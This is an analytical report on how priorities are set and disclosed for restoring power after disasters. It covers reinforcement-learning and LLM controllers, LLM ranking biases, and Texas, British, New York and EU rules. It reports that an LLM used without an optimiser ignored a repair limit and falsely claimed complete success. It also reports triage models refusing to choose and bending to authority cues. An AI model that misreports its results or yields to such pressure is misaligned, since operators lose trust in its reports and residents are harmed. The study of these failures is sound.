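Many learning systems also need records of past repairs, which can reflect an older ranking rule. The best example is *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration*, a study of Tallahassee, Florida, by Jiang and colleagues. The city gave the researchers household records of repair requests and electricity use for 2018, the year of Hurricane Michael.

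Officials told researchers that they had trouble finding out in real time which areas had power after a hurricane, so they often used the number of repair requests from each area to decide the restoration order. Areas that sent ten or fewer requests had outages 34.19% longer than areas that sent more. Outages were also longer in poorer areas, with a correlation of −0.61 between average income and duration. About 40% of outages ended within two days, but more than 12% of residents were without power for over four days.

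Jiang and colleagues attribute the low number of requests from disadvantaged areas to residents not knowing how to submit them. Suppose two areas each have 400 homes without power, and one household in ten reports the outage in the first area but only one in fifty does in the second. The city would receive 40 requests from the first area and eight from the second, so a rule based on requests would treat the first area as five times as badly affected.

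The 34.19% difference doesn't prove that this happened. Some areas may have sent few requests because few homes there had lost power, and a most-customers-first rule would also put those areas late in the queue. Dividing requests by the number of homes without power would help separate the two explanations. The correlation of −0.61 between income and outage length means that income alone could account for about 37% of the variation in outage length, but it also doesn't adjust for damage.

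Even so, the officials' account shows that request counts influenced the order, which satellite images and outage totals can't show. A city whose meters report outages automatically should have less of this problem.

### Why a learner can favour predictable areas

Past repair times varied more in some parts of Tallahassee than in others, and areas with few requests supplied less data for predicting repair times. Jiang and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning tends to favour less uncertain choices, because errors add up over a long plan. Areas with plentiful, consistent data may therefore be served first for reasons unrelated to need.

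Suppose one crew must repair two areas with equal numbers of customers. Area X always takes five hours. Area Y takes two or six hours with equal probability, for an average of four.

| Order | Average wait in X | Average wait in Y | Average for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 5 hours | 9 hours | 7 hours |
| Y first | 9 hours | 4 hours | 6.5 hours |

Repairing Y first gives the shorter average wait. But a program that plans for the worst case would start with X, because X's worst case is five hours and Y's is six. The program favors the predictable area because of how it handles uncertainty, and this makes the result worse by the program's own measure.

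Many learning methods, including the one the Tallahassee researchers adapted, are cautious by design. They keep two estimates of how good an action is and use the lower one, to avoid overrating an action because of a lucky result. The two estimates usually differ most where data are scarce, so the method can lower the scores of areas that sent few requests.

### Calibrating by income and limiting the gap

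The proposed remedy has two parts. The first improves the predictions by giving a range of repair times for each area instead of one number. A statistical model estimates a range that should contain the true repair time in 90% of cases, and the researchers check it against past repairs that the model has not used. If too many of those repair times fall outside their ranges, the ranges need to be wider.

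The usual method makes one correction for the whole city, which can hide differences between income groups. For example, the corrected ranges might contain 96% of repair times in high-income areas, 92% in middle-income areas and 82% in low-income areas. The average is 90%, but the predictions are much less reliable for the poorest group. Jiang and colleagues calculate a separate correction for each income group, so that each group's ranges should contain 90% of its repair times.

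In the tests, coverage reached the target in all three income groups, though it was slightly lower than before in high-income areas. The ranges for low-income areas were also 11.4% to 15.0% narrower than under two standard methods. A separate correction wouldn't necessarily narrow them, but the new model also uses the income group as an input, which may have helped.

The second part limits the difference in outage length between income groups. The study measures this difference with the Wasserstein distance, which compares whole distributions instead of averages. For two groups with the same number of areas, the distance can be calculated by sorting each group's outages from shortest to longest, pairing them off and averaging the differences. If one group has outages of 20, 40 and 60 hours and the other has 30, 45 and 90, the differences are 10, 5 and 30 hours, and the distance is 15 hours.

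The researchers set a limit of 8 for the largest distance between any two income groups. During training, the program multiplies the distance by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises while the distance is above the limit and falls while it is below. The policy can still exceed the limit, and over ten experiments the average distance was 8.69.

| Repair order | Average outage (hours) | Largest gap between income groups (hours) |
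|---|---|---|
| Actual order in 2018 | 57.5 | 17.3 |
| Nearest area first | 53.3 | 16.4 |
| Route planner | 49.3 | 11.4 |
| Best earlier learning method | 47.5 | 10.1 |
| New method | 45.8 | 8.7 |

The new method shortened the average outage by 3.60% and reduced the gap between income groups by 14.19% compared with the best earlier method. Compared with the actual restoration order, the reductions were 20.44% and 49.87%.

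Most of the improvement over the actual order didn't require a fairness rule. The route planner is designed only to minimise repair and travel time, yet it achieved about 69% of the total reduction in the gap, so replacing the request-based order by itself helped poorer areas. The new method's fairness features may not account for all of the last 1.4 hours of the reduction, because the method also differs from the best earlier one in ways unrelated to income.

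The simulation is much simpler than restoring power after a real hurricane. One repair team visits 55 census tracts in turn, with repair times drawn from a year of records. A real utility has many crews, and one broken feeder can cut off several tracts at once. The average also gives each tract the same weight, however many people live there. The study can show that request counts are a risky basis for a restoration order and that a better order was possible in the model. Because it covers only one city and one hurricane, it can't show that other utilities would gain 3.60% or that the same income gap exists elsewhere.

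### A language model in the control loop

The language-model system of Chowdhury and Li, from November 2026, needs no training on past outages. Five agents, each a copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its own instructions, share the work with ordinary software:

1. Ordinary software lists every feasible action: serving a load, repairing a line, closing a switch or starting a generator. The scoring formula described earlier then produces a shortlist.
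2. A guidance agent recommends which types of action to prefer and which places to focus on.
3. A planning agent combines shortlisted actions into four to six plans, each with three to six steps.
4. Ordinary software simulates each plan and checks voltages and line loads.
5. A decision agent selects one plan, and the system carries out only its first action.
6. A memory agent records the result, and an explanation agent writes down the reasons for the choice. The process then starts again.

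This arrangement protects well against physical mistakes. The language model can't invent a switch that doesn't exist, and the software cancels any action that would overload a line.

The protection doesn't cover priorities. The decision agent's instructions are to "Prefer feasible plans, more critical restoration, and stronger weighted restoration." Suppose one plan restores two critical loads and two units of weighted load, and another restores one critical load and three units. The instructions don't specify how much weighted load one critical load is worth, so the language model has to decide.

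The system has a formula that could be used to choose between the plans. It adds weighted load and the number of critical loads, each multiplied by a number that operators can change, and subtracts penalties for breaking physical limits. If an extra critical load counted for more than one unit of weighted load, the first plan would score higher. But the system uses this formula only when the decision agent gives an invalid answer, which never happened in the tests on the largest network.

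Chowdhury and Li tested the system in 25 scenarios on each of three networks. The table gives the average weighted load restored after ten actions, with critical load in brackets.

| Method | 33-point network | 69-point network | 118-point network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents | 2.82 (0.53) | 3.20 (0.93) | 3.23 (0.67) |
| Tree search | 2.73 (0.50) | 3.01 (0.87) | 2.47 (0.61) |
| One agent | 2.55 (0.38) | 2.38 (0.36) | 2.26 (0.28) |
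| Best reinforcement learner | 2.02 (0.20) | 2.39 (0.46) | 2.18 (0.41) |

The five agents restored the most weighted load in every test, including a second set with 15 actions. They beat tree search, a conventional method that simulates possible sequences of actions, by only 3% to 7% in five of the six comparisons. In the other, on the largest network with ten actions, they led by 31%.

The most informative comparison is with a single agent that used the same language model, shortlist, priority weights and physical checks as the five agents, but did all the reasoning in one step. On the largest network, it restored less than half as much critical load as the five agents did. An operator who read only the weights could not have predicted this difference.

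The five-agent system took an average of 48 minutes per 15-action scenario on the largest network, or about three minutes per action. That would be fast enough for repairs that take hours, but probably too slow for an emergency in which operators have 30 minutes to cut load.

### Explaining a weight and justifying it

Chowdhury and Li publish one of the system's explanations. On the 33-point network, the system chose to restore the load at point 5, then those at points 6 and 8. According to the explanation, this plan restored a critical load, achieved strong weighted restoration and needed no repairs first. The alternatives were feasible but restored less weighted load or no critical load.

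An operator can compare this with the simulation results and spot a mistake, but it doesn't explain why the load at point 5 is critical. In these experiments, the test generator assigns weights and critical loads, and they change between scenarios. In another scenario, the load at point 5 could be ordinary, and the explanation agent could explain just as clearly why it should wait.

The same gap appears in a system that helps operators restore grid sensors after a disaster, described in *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (Arka, Sakib and colleagues, 2026). An optimiser chooses which sensors to repair, a language model explains the choice and a person approves it. When asked which zone should have the highest priority, the model named Zone 0 and cited its "high weight of 10.0". The weights stand in for features such as hospitals, but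 the answer doesn't explain why Zone 0 should have a weight of 10.

Arka and colleagues compared eight of the model's explanations with explanations a person had written from the same scores and budgets, and found all eight consistent. This is good evidence that the model reported the calculation accurately, which is what the researchers set out to test. The test did not check whether the inputs were right, so a model could pass just as easily if someone had entered 10 for the wrong zone.

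A language model without the optimiser did badly, so accurate reporting still matters. When asked to solve the whole problem at once, the model switched on every failed sensor immediately, ignoring the limit on repairs, and reported complete success. Another version worked step by step but made inconsistent decisions, improved coverage by only 20% to 30% and never finished the restoration.

Justifying a weight requires reasons from outside the program. A utility might explain that point 5 ranks ahead of a larger supermarket because it is a dialysis clinic without a generator, and its patients have no alternative nearby. People could then challenge the facts or the judgement. If the utility said only that point 5 has a "high weight", they could only ask where the weight came from.

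### How language models rank people

If the instructions don't specify how to resolve a trade-off, the language model's own tendencies can affect the result. Researchers have tested these tendencies mainly in medicine and social services, not in power restoration.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had three models compare people two at a time for homelessness services and emergency care. They looked first for circular preferences. A model might put a water plant ahead of a shelter and the shelter ahead of a clinic, but then put the clinic ahead of the water plant. No ranking can satisfy all three answers. The study measures this with a coefficient of consistency:

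consistency = 1 − (number of circular triples ÷ largest possible number)

Five sites can produce at most five circular triples, so one circular triple gives a score of 0.8. The researchers also repeated the process and compared the rankings, counting the pairs that appeared in the same order both times. Five sites make ten pairs, so two rankings that agree on eight and disagree on two score (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6.

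A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Llama had the fewest contradictions within a run, but Qwen's rankings were the most similar across runs. DeepSeek often came between them. A utility that checked only for contradictions could therefore choose a model that gives a different order each time. Pokharel and colleagues point out that neither measure can detect a model whose bias is perfectly consistent.

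The description of the situation can affect a model's choice as much as the cases do. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026), six models chose whether to treat a patient with a hand injury or one with an ear complaint first. When the setting was described as a disaster, four of the six switched to the hand injury. This is reasonable if people need their hands to survive a disaster, as they may, but the instructions didn't mention that. Claude declined to choose in 39 of 200 runs, and Qwen in 30. Without the disaster setting, Qwen chose the ear complaint in 199 of 200 runs, although it had ranked the hand injury higher in a general list.

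A restoration program would need a plan for refusals, such as the fallback formula in Chowdhury and Li's system. It would also need tests of how small changes in wording affect the order, because operators describe the same storm in different ways.

Pressure from an authority may also influence a model's choices. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) has models choose between seven patients arriving by private ambulance from a residential community and 15 arriving on foot from a bus terminal. It adds a sentence stating that the chief doctor prefers one group, then switches the preference to the other. Comparing the two versions separates a model's response to authority from its own preference between the groups. The same method would work for a note that an executive wants the business district restored first. *Position is Power* (2025)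 studies bias from system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and already includes infrastructure repair among its test cases.

Some researchers have used language models to stand in for the public. In *LLM-Based Community Surveys for Operational Decision Making in Interconnected Utility Infrastructures*, Okeukwu-Ogbonnaya, Amatapu and colleagues (2025) generated 200 imaginary residents with different ages, jobs and disaster experiences. Each one chose between pairs of power and water repairs in three communities, and another program combined the answers into a single order. The method applies when the network no longer determines which repair comes next.

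The prompts included each community's social vulnerability score, which could influence the imaginary residents' answers. The paper acknowledges that any fairness in the results reflects the "values embedded in our prompts" and describes plans to compare the method with real surveys. Until then, the method can't show what residents want, though it may help a utility design questions.

### Reading and changing the priorities

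A utility that wanted to raise the priority of dialysis clinics would face a different task with each type of system.

| System | Where the priorities are | How to change them |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | In the weights and limits of its formula | Edit a number and run it again |
| Learned policy | In the training reward, and indirectly throughout the trained network | Edit the reward, retrain the policy and test it |
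| Language model | In the weights it receives, its instructions and its original training | Edit the weights or instructions and test many cases |

The optimiser is the easiest to inspect because an engineer can change a weight and see the new order, though the weights may be as arbitrary as the 15 numbers in the learning experiments. Its main disadvantages are that it needs an accurate model of the network and can perform poorly when forecasts are wrong.

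A learned policy can react within milliseconds, but its priorities are much harder to read. The 15 weights come from a 2022 system whose neural network has more than 129,000 connections between its inner layers, none of which is labelled as the priority given to hospitals. The reward shows what the researchers wanted the policy to do, but they can find out what it does only by testing it.

Changing a weight after training may also have no effect. In *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience*, the priority weights are part of the reward but not of the state, so the trained policy never receives them. An operator who raised a clinic's weight from 0.5 to 1.0 would have to retrain the policy. With the paper's design, retraining for a new task takes two to four practice runs instead of 15 to 20. But the experiments varied demand and kept the weights fixed, so they don't show how well the policy would adapt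 to new priorities.

Wang and colleagues give each crew and mobile generator its own policy so that they can keep working if communications fail. That could be very valuable after a hurricane, but if officials changed their priorities during the storm, they might be unable to update crews they couldn't reach.

A language model is the easiest to change because it accepts new instructions in plain words, but it may be the hardest to change reliably. Adding "put dialysis clinics first" takes seconds, but someone would then have to check whether the model follows the instruction when a clinic competes with a water plant, and whether it still does after the supplier updates the model.

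A utility could also combine these methods and keep the priorities outside the part that learns. The 2022 researchers did this in the first stage of their training. Their learner decided only how much power to draw from each source, and a simple rule gave that power to loads in order of weight. Changing a weight would then change the order immediately, although the learner might need retraining to save the right amount of energy for later. The researchers used the rule only in that first stage because, if restoring one load would break a voltage limit, every load below it on the list also goes without power. Allocating the power with an optimiser instead would avoid this problem and leave the weights where an operator can read and edit them.

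## Who sets the priorities today, and what must they disclose?

Usually no single body decides what a priority weight should be, even when an operator can edit it. Lawmakers name the kinds of customer that deserve protection, regulators define who qualifies, the grid operator sets the size of an emergency cut, and the utility turns these decisions into a list of feeders or repair jobs. Anyone can read the laws and rules, but the numbers that put a clinic ahead of a pumping station are usually in the utility's plans and software settings.

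### Who decides what in Texas

Texas lawmakers changed part of this chain after the blackouts of February 2021. The Texas Utilities Code's *Critical Natural Gas Facilities and Entities* requires the Public Utility Commission, which regulates electricity, to work with the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, to designate critical gas facilities. Their rules must ensure that ERCOT and the utilities receive the list, and that the listed sites get priority for power when utilities shed load. But the law lets each utility rank the listed sites against one another, both for keeping power on and for restoring it.

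The Railroad Commission's rule, in the Texas Administrative Code, covers many kinds of sites, including underground gas storage and facilities that dispose of salty water from wells. Operators of sites that need electricity must send the sites' details to the utilities, which didn't know about most of these sites in 2021.

A long list of critical sites leaves fewer feeders to share the cuts, as it did in 2021. While the Railroad Commission was drafting the rule, a group of utilities called the Joint TDUs asked it to sort gas sites into "tiers" of criticality. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Critical Natural Gas Guidance* does use tiers, and Tier One includes the pipelines that supply blackstart plants and other gas-fired power stations. The tiers help an operator choose between two gas sites, but not between a pipeline compressor and a hospital.

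| Who | What they settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Critical gas sites get priority in load shedding | How much priority |
| Railroad Commission | Which gas sites count as critical | Their order |
| Public Utility Commission | Which other loads are critical, and the gas tiers | How gas sites rank against hospitals or homes |
| ERCOT | How many megawatts to cut, and when | Which customers to cut |
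| Utility | Which feeders to cut and which repairs to do first | Anything it leaves at the software's default setting |

The gaps in the last column can matter more than the rules. Suppose a regulator requires two utilities to prioritise critical facilities such as water plants. Both could truthfully report that they do, even if one gives each facility a weight of 10 and the other a weight of 1,000, compared with 1 for an ordinary customer. If all repairs take equally long, the first utility would restore a water plant after every tap line with more than ten homes. The second would restore it before every tap line and many whole feeders.

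### What a medical designation gives a customer

The Texas Administrative Code's definition of critical loads includes wastewater facilities and customers with life-sustaining equipment at home, but the rules don't guarantee that these customers will keep their power or get it back early.

Texas has two medical designations. Critical care status is for households where someone needs an electrical device to stay alive, and chronic condition status is for people whose serious condition would get worse without electrical equipment, heating or cooling. Both carry safeguards against disconnection, mainly for unpaid bills. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Substantive Rules Applicable to Electric Service Providers* (2018) states explicitly that neither status guarantees an uninterrupted supply. The same is true of hospitals and other critical loads. Oncor, the utility serving Dallas, tells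 customers who can't do without electricity to "make other arrangements".

Utilities give this warning partly out of honesty, since none can promise power through an ice storm, and partly because they usually switch whole feeders, not single homes. But neither reason explains why the status should have no effect on repairs. A dispatcher choosing between two broken tap lines of the same size could put the one with a ventilator user first with almost no harm to anyone else. The warning doesn't prevent a utility from doing this, but customers can't tell from their designation whether it does.

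Applying also takes some effort. TNMP, another Texas utility, asks customers to download a form and take it to their physician, who must complete it and send it in, as the company won't accept it from the customer. TNMP then checks the form and notifies the customer and their electricity retailer. According to the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *PUC Critical Care Form* (2024), applying doesn't guarantee either status. The designation also expires, so the household must renew it.

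Eligible households can drop out at each of these steps. Suppose 70% of them hear about the scheme, 80% of those get a physician to apply and 90% of those renew on time. Only about half of eligible households are then on the register. These percentages are invented, but the result is not far from the registration rate in the New York City survey. The medical check does help by keeping the list short enough for a utility to telephone or visit everyone on it.

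Lawmakers can also change who qualifies for critical care status. A Texas bill, *S.B. No. 271*, would extend it to people who depend on a lift to enter or leave their homes. A wheelchair user on the tenth floor may be in no danger for the first few hours of an outage, but can't get to a powered shelter without the lift. The bill would put that person, who may only need help getting out, in the same category as someone on a ventilator, who needs power within hours.

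### California and Britain

California's and Britain's medical schemes differ in who may register, but both provide information and practical help more than priority in restoration.

| Scheme | Who qualifies | Who decides | What follows | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Medical Baseline | People who rely on medical equipment or need extra heating or cooling for certain conditions | A medical practitioner certifies the need and the utility enrols the household | Cheaper electricity and extra warnings before a wildfire shutoff | Eligibility rules, and a report after each shutoff |
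| Britain's Priority Services Register | A broad group that includes pensioners, disabled people, families with young children and device users | Customers apply themselves to a supplier or network operator | Notice of planned cuts and extra help during outages | Eligibility rules |
| Britain's protected sites | Sites such as major hospitals that meet government criteria | The site applies to its network operator | Exemption from rotating cuts, where the wiring allows it | The criteria |

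In California, utilities sometimes switch off power lines in dry, windy weather to avoid starting wildfires. State guidelines call for utilities to warn most customers one or two days ahead when the forecast allows. If a Medical Baseline customer doesn't respond to calls and messages, the utility should try to reach them in person. A warning is more useful here than in most emergencies because the utility knows about the outage before it begins, which gives people who rely on medical devices time to charge batteries or leave. A warning helps much less after an earthquake or a sudden equipment failure.

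Britain's register is easier to join because applicants don't need a doctor's certificate. That probably brings in more of the people who would be in danger, but it also brings in many who would not. A dispatcher who gave every registered household the same priority weight would treat a healthy 68-year-old and a ventilator user alike. The register can therefore be useful for deciding whom to contact but unsuitable for setting weights, unless the utility also records why each person is on it.

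The Electricity Supply Emergency Code is the British government's plan for rotating disconnections during a severe national shortage. It divides customers into 18 lettered groups and cuts them off in three-hour periods. People on the Priority Services Register are not exempt. Customers can look up their letter in advance and, once the government publishes a schedule, work out when their power will be off, so an unusually large part of the disconnection order is public. A household with a four-hour battery could plan for a three-hour cut, although two cuts close together might leave too little time to recharge.

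### Two published rankings

Some services other than electricity do have an explicit ranking. When gas runs short in Texas, the Railroad Commission of Texas requires gas utilities without an approved plan of their own to supply customers in a fixed order. The ranking applies to firm deliveries, which are those that a contract doesn't allow the supplier to interrupt at will. It begins:

1. "Human needs" customers, such as homes and hospitals, and the local gas networks that serve them
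2. Power stations
3. Factories and businesses that need a minimum amount of gas to prevent physical harm and have no other fuel
4. Small industrial and ordinary commercial customers

This is strict priority, so no amount of benefit at a lower level can outweigh a higher one, and residents can check which level they are in. Putting homes first is also practical, because if a local gas network loses pressure, workers may have to visit every building to shut off the supply and relight appliances.

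The gas and electricity rules can conflict. The gas rule puts homes ahead of power stations, while the electricity rules protect gas equipment when utilities cut power to homes. Many gas furnaces need an electric fan, so a home at the top of the gas ranking can still lose heat when its power is cut. Each regulator's ranking makes sense for its own network, but neither alone minimises the number of cold homes.

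In the United States, the Telecommunications Service Priority program ranks communications lines for restoration. The Federal Communications Commission created it in 1988, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs it. An organisation applies for priority on a particular line, such as the one that carries emergency calls to a 911 centre. Applicants outside the federal government need a federal sponsor. The government assigns the line a restoration level from 1, the highest, to 5. After a failure, the telephone company must work on lines with a level before those without one, starting with level 1 and moving down to level 5. Lines for national-security leadership can get the top level, while those for public health and safety usually rank below them.

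Under this programme, the government sets the ranking and the telephone company follows it, so the company can't quietly decide whether hospitals get a weight of 10 or 1,000. But organisations must apply and usually pay the company for the service, so a poor rural clinic may be missing from the ranking even if it would qualify. The ranking also excludes ordinary households whose only link to emergency help is their telephone line.

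A telephone company can often identify and repair one organisation's circuit separately, but an electric utility can rarely do this for one customer on a shared feeder. An electrical version of the programme would therefore have to rank feeders or repair jobs, and the utility would have to decide how to combine the ranks of all the customers each one affects.

### Cutting data centres before homes

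A newer kind of priority rule identifies customers that should lose power early. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, applies to very large electricity users (generally 75 MW or more), many of which are data centres. Sites that connect after 31 December 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them during load shedding. In an emergency, ERCOT can also have such sites reduce their demand or switch to their own backup generators before utilities start rotating outages. The law exempts critical gas facilities and industrial customers with critical status.

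Disconnecting one data centre can save a great deal of power. If a home draws 4 kW on a freezing night, a 300 MW data centre uses as much as 75,000 homes. A data centre that size often has its own grid connection, so it can be disconnected without cutting power to the surrounding streets, and many data centres have backup generators.

A controller that minimised economic loss might cut power to homes before larger businesses. On the one-hour values from Brattle's Texas survey, cutting 300 MW for an hour would cost about $1.2 million for homes and $6.8 million for larger businesses. Cutting the businesses instead would add $5.6 million in losses to spare 75,000 homes an hour without power, an implied price of about $75 per home.

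If the data centre can run on its own generators at, say, $400 per MWh, cutting its grid power costs about $120,000, roughly a tenth of the loss to the homes. Even a planner who cared only about money would then cut power to the data centre rather than the homes. The case for the Texas rule is therefore strongest where the site has working backup and enough fuel.

The main objection is that other people depend on a data centre's computers. A site may hold hospital records or run software that dispatches ambulances. The exemption for industrial customers might not cover such a site, because Reliant, a Texas electricity retailer, says critical industrial status depends on whether an outage would create a danger on the customer's own premises. When a data centre loses power, the danger may be at a hospital 200 miles away. Companies can move some computing to other sites, so it would be better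 to ask which services a site can't move than to treat all data centres alike.

Diesel generators also pollute the air nearby. The rule applies mainly to new sites, so developers who object that the risk of interruption makes Texas a less attractive place to build can take that risk into account before they invest. Households had no comparable chance to choose their place in the queue.

### What residents can see

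Customers mostly learn the restoration order by watching whose power comes back. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Adopting Amendments to §25.52* requires utilities to keep an online outage tracker in English and Spanish. A tracker helps families decide whether to stay home or leave, and data saved from it throughout a storm could show which areas waited longest. But residents can't learn from it whether a crew is on another street because that street has more customers or because the program gave it a higher weight.

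Utilities have a reasonable case for keeping some details private. A full list of critical feeders could help an attacker, and a list of medical device users could expose their health problems to a burglar or an insurer. These risks are a reason to withhold names and locations, but a utility could still publish the weight it gives to dialysis clinics without identifying the feeders that supply them.

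### New York's inventory of AI

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission began to require utilities to report their use of AI as part of an inquiry. Walton reports that the inquiry covers gas, water and electric utilities. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities must report twice a year on how they use AI and what kind, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due within 60 days. The concerns behind the inquiry include privacy and made-up answers from AI.

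The duty covers at least part of outage management. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists outage modelling among those uses, along with inspections and customer service. But a utility's account of how it uses AI needn't include its priorities. It could report that it uses machine learning to predict damage and assign crews without disclosing that a hospital has a weight of 10.

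The focus on AI also leaves out older software. An ordinary scoring formula like the one in Eversource's crew program is neither machine learning nor generative AI, so a New York utility with a similar program might not have to report it. Yet the formula's coefficients can affect who waits as much as a trained network can. The commission could ask utilities to state their priorities in the emergency response plans they already submit for its approval, whether they use a spreadsheet or a language model.

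A regular inventory is still useful because a regulator can't ask what a learned policy's reward contains until it knows the policy exists. A report every six months would also show when a utility moves from using algorithms to forecast outages to using them to choose repairs.

NERC's reliability standards require transmission control rooms to have certified human operators in charge of real-time decisions, whatever advisory software they use. But US law excludes local distribution from those standards, except where it affects the high-voltage grid, as load shedding does. This leaves most decisions about which street to repair first to state regulators and utilities.

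### Would the European AI Act cover a restoration program?

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as managing risks, keeping records and arranging human oversight. One high-risk category covers safety components used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people's health, safety and property.

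A restoration program affects people's safety, but it is less clear that it "directly" protects them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret "directly" narrowly. In its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald explains that systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost are outside the category. The operator's government must also have designated it as a critical entity, so the same program could be high-risk at one utility and not at another.

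The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* don't include a program that chooses a restoration order. The first four rows below come from those examples, and the last two are inferences from them.

| What the AI system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Forecasts demand to help optimise the grid | No |
| Warns a control centre of a likely outage | No |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution or shutdowns | Yes |
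| Controls traffic signals and gives some road users priority | Yes |
| Ranks storm repairs for a dispatcher to approve | Probably not |
| Sheds load automatically to prevent the grid from collapsing | Probably |

The traffic example is the best argument for classifying a repair program as high-risk. The Commission calls the traffic system high-risk partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. A bad restoration order could similarly leave a hospital without power. But the traffic system changes the signals itself, while a repair program usually advises a person. The Commission excludes the outage-warning system partly because a false warning doesn't cause an outage. A bad restoration order doesn't cause one either, but it can make one last for days.

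The draft doesn't draw this line consistently. It also classes as not high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, although that system is very similar to the one in the third row. The final version may be clearer. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt it by the end of 2026. The guidelines aren't law, but national authorities will probably start from them.

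Lawmakers postponed these duties for qualifying systems until 2 December 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*. McCann FitzGerald adds that systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by August 2030. A private utility that installs a restoration program in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting the duties. Changing one priority weight probably wouldn't count as a significant design change, even if it moved thousands of people down the queue.

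### Three exceptions for infrastructure

The Act also exempts infrastructure from three duties that would tell outsiders most about a system's priorities.

The European Commission's *Article 27* requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to assess how their use of many kinds of high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights. They must identify the groups likely to be affected, the harm those groups could suffer, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. Infrastructure systems are exempt, but if a restoration program were covered, its assessment would have to consider device users and the neighbourhoods that usually wait longest.

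Most high-risk systems also go into a largely public EU database. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires infrastructure systems to be listed in national registers instead. A national authority would know that the program exists, but the Act doesn't guarantee that residents can find out.

The third exception is to the European Commission's *Article 86*, which gives people a right to learn what part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and the main elements of that decision. Suppose a program recommends waiting until the third day to restore a street's power, a dispatcher agrees, and a resident's oxygen machine stops. The resident has no right to an explanation under Article 86. If the program isn't a safety component, it isn't high-risk, and if it is one, the exception for infrastructure applies. The resident would have to rely on another law or on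 the utility's willingness to answer.

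## How could a controller's priorities be stated, tested and contested?

Even where the law gives residents no right to an explanation, a utility can publish its controller's priorities and let people challenge them. One way to do this has five steps. People have tried a version of each somewhere, but utilities don't appear to have combined all five for storm repairs.

| Step | What it produces | Closest thing tried so far |
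|---|---|---|
| Priority statement | Hard limits, weights, units, data sources and the body that approved each | Sweden's plan for power shortages |
| Sensitivity test | The changes that would reverse the order | Simulated rules for US kidney transplants |
| Replay | Waits in past storms under another rule, by area, facility type and medical need | Simulations in New England, Tallahassee and German kidney allocation |
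| Log | Inputs, proposals, rejected options and human overrides | Codes that show why a transplant patient lost a turn |
| Review | Changes to weights or data after each event | Corrected waiting times for Black kidney patients |

Much of the evidence comes from organ transplantation because transplant systems ration scarce organs under published rules and keep detailed records. The comparison with infrastructure repair is limited because a transplant list ranks individual patients, while one repair can reconnect thousands of people with very different needs.

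### A statement for three broken lines

In the earlier three-job example, one crew has to repair lines A, B and C. An invented priority statement for it might look like this:

| Entry | Value | Data source | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Every line with a device user has power within 10 hours | Outage records | State regulator |
| Economic loss | Dollars per hour, at face value | Customer survey | State regulator |
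| Device user without power | $6,000 per person per hour | Public panel and medical advisers | State regulator |
| Number of device users | 6 on line A, 12 on line C | Medical register | Utility |
| Repair times | 4 hours for A, 3 for B, 2 for C | Damage inspectors | Storm manager |

Smith's rule then gives C a score of 36,300, B 30,000 and A 10,500, so the order is C, B, A. The last column separates value judgements from facts. For example, a storm manager who learns that a pole has snapped can change a repair time, but not the $6,000.

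Stating a weight in more than one unit helps people judge it. An outage costs each home on line A $2.50 an hour, so a weight of $6,000 an hour for one device user makes that person count as much as 2,400 homes, which is every home on the line. Someone who was comfortable with $6,000 may find that startling, and might decide that the weight is too high or that $2.50 is too little for an hour without power.

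### Which changes reverse the order?

A sensitivity test changes one entry at a time until the order changes.

| Entry | Current value | Order changes if it is | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device-user hour | $6,000 | below $4,950 | B-C-A |
| Device-user hour | $6,000 | above $19,000 | C-A-B |
| Hourly loss on line B | $90,000 | above $108,900 | B-C-A |
| Repair time for line C | 2 hours | above 2 hours 25 minutes | B-C-A |
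| Device users on line C | 12 | 9 or fewer | B-C-A |
| Hourly loss per home | $2 to $2.50 | above $35 | C-A-B |
| Hard limit | 10 hours | below 9 hours | C-A-B |

A repair that takes half an hour longer than expected would reverse the choice between C and B. Line A's last place is much more secure, unless someone tightens the hard limit. All three repairs together take nine hours, so any shorter limit would force the crew to repair B last, because it is the only line without device users, and would add $342,000 in losses.

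Testing one entry at a time can miss combinations that change the ranking. C would still come first if either the weight on a device-user hour were 10% lower or line B's losses were 10% higher, but B would come first if both were true.

Poor data can affect the restoration order as much as the weight does. If only about 40% of device users were on the register, as in the New York City survey, the program would count five on line C and two on line A and choose B-C-A. The regulator would have to raise the weight to more than $11,880 to put C first again. A higher weight would not help a street where nobody has registered, so finding the missing people would be a better solution.

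Transplant planners have run tests like this on a large scale. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a program that simulates a year of kidney allocation in about 15 seconds, down from more than six hours. The paper reports results from 50,000 simulations, which would have taken one computer about 34 years at the old speed. Committee members could explore the trade-offs on an interactive website.

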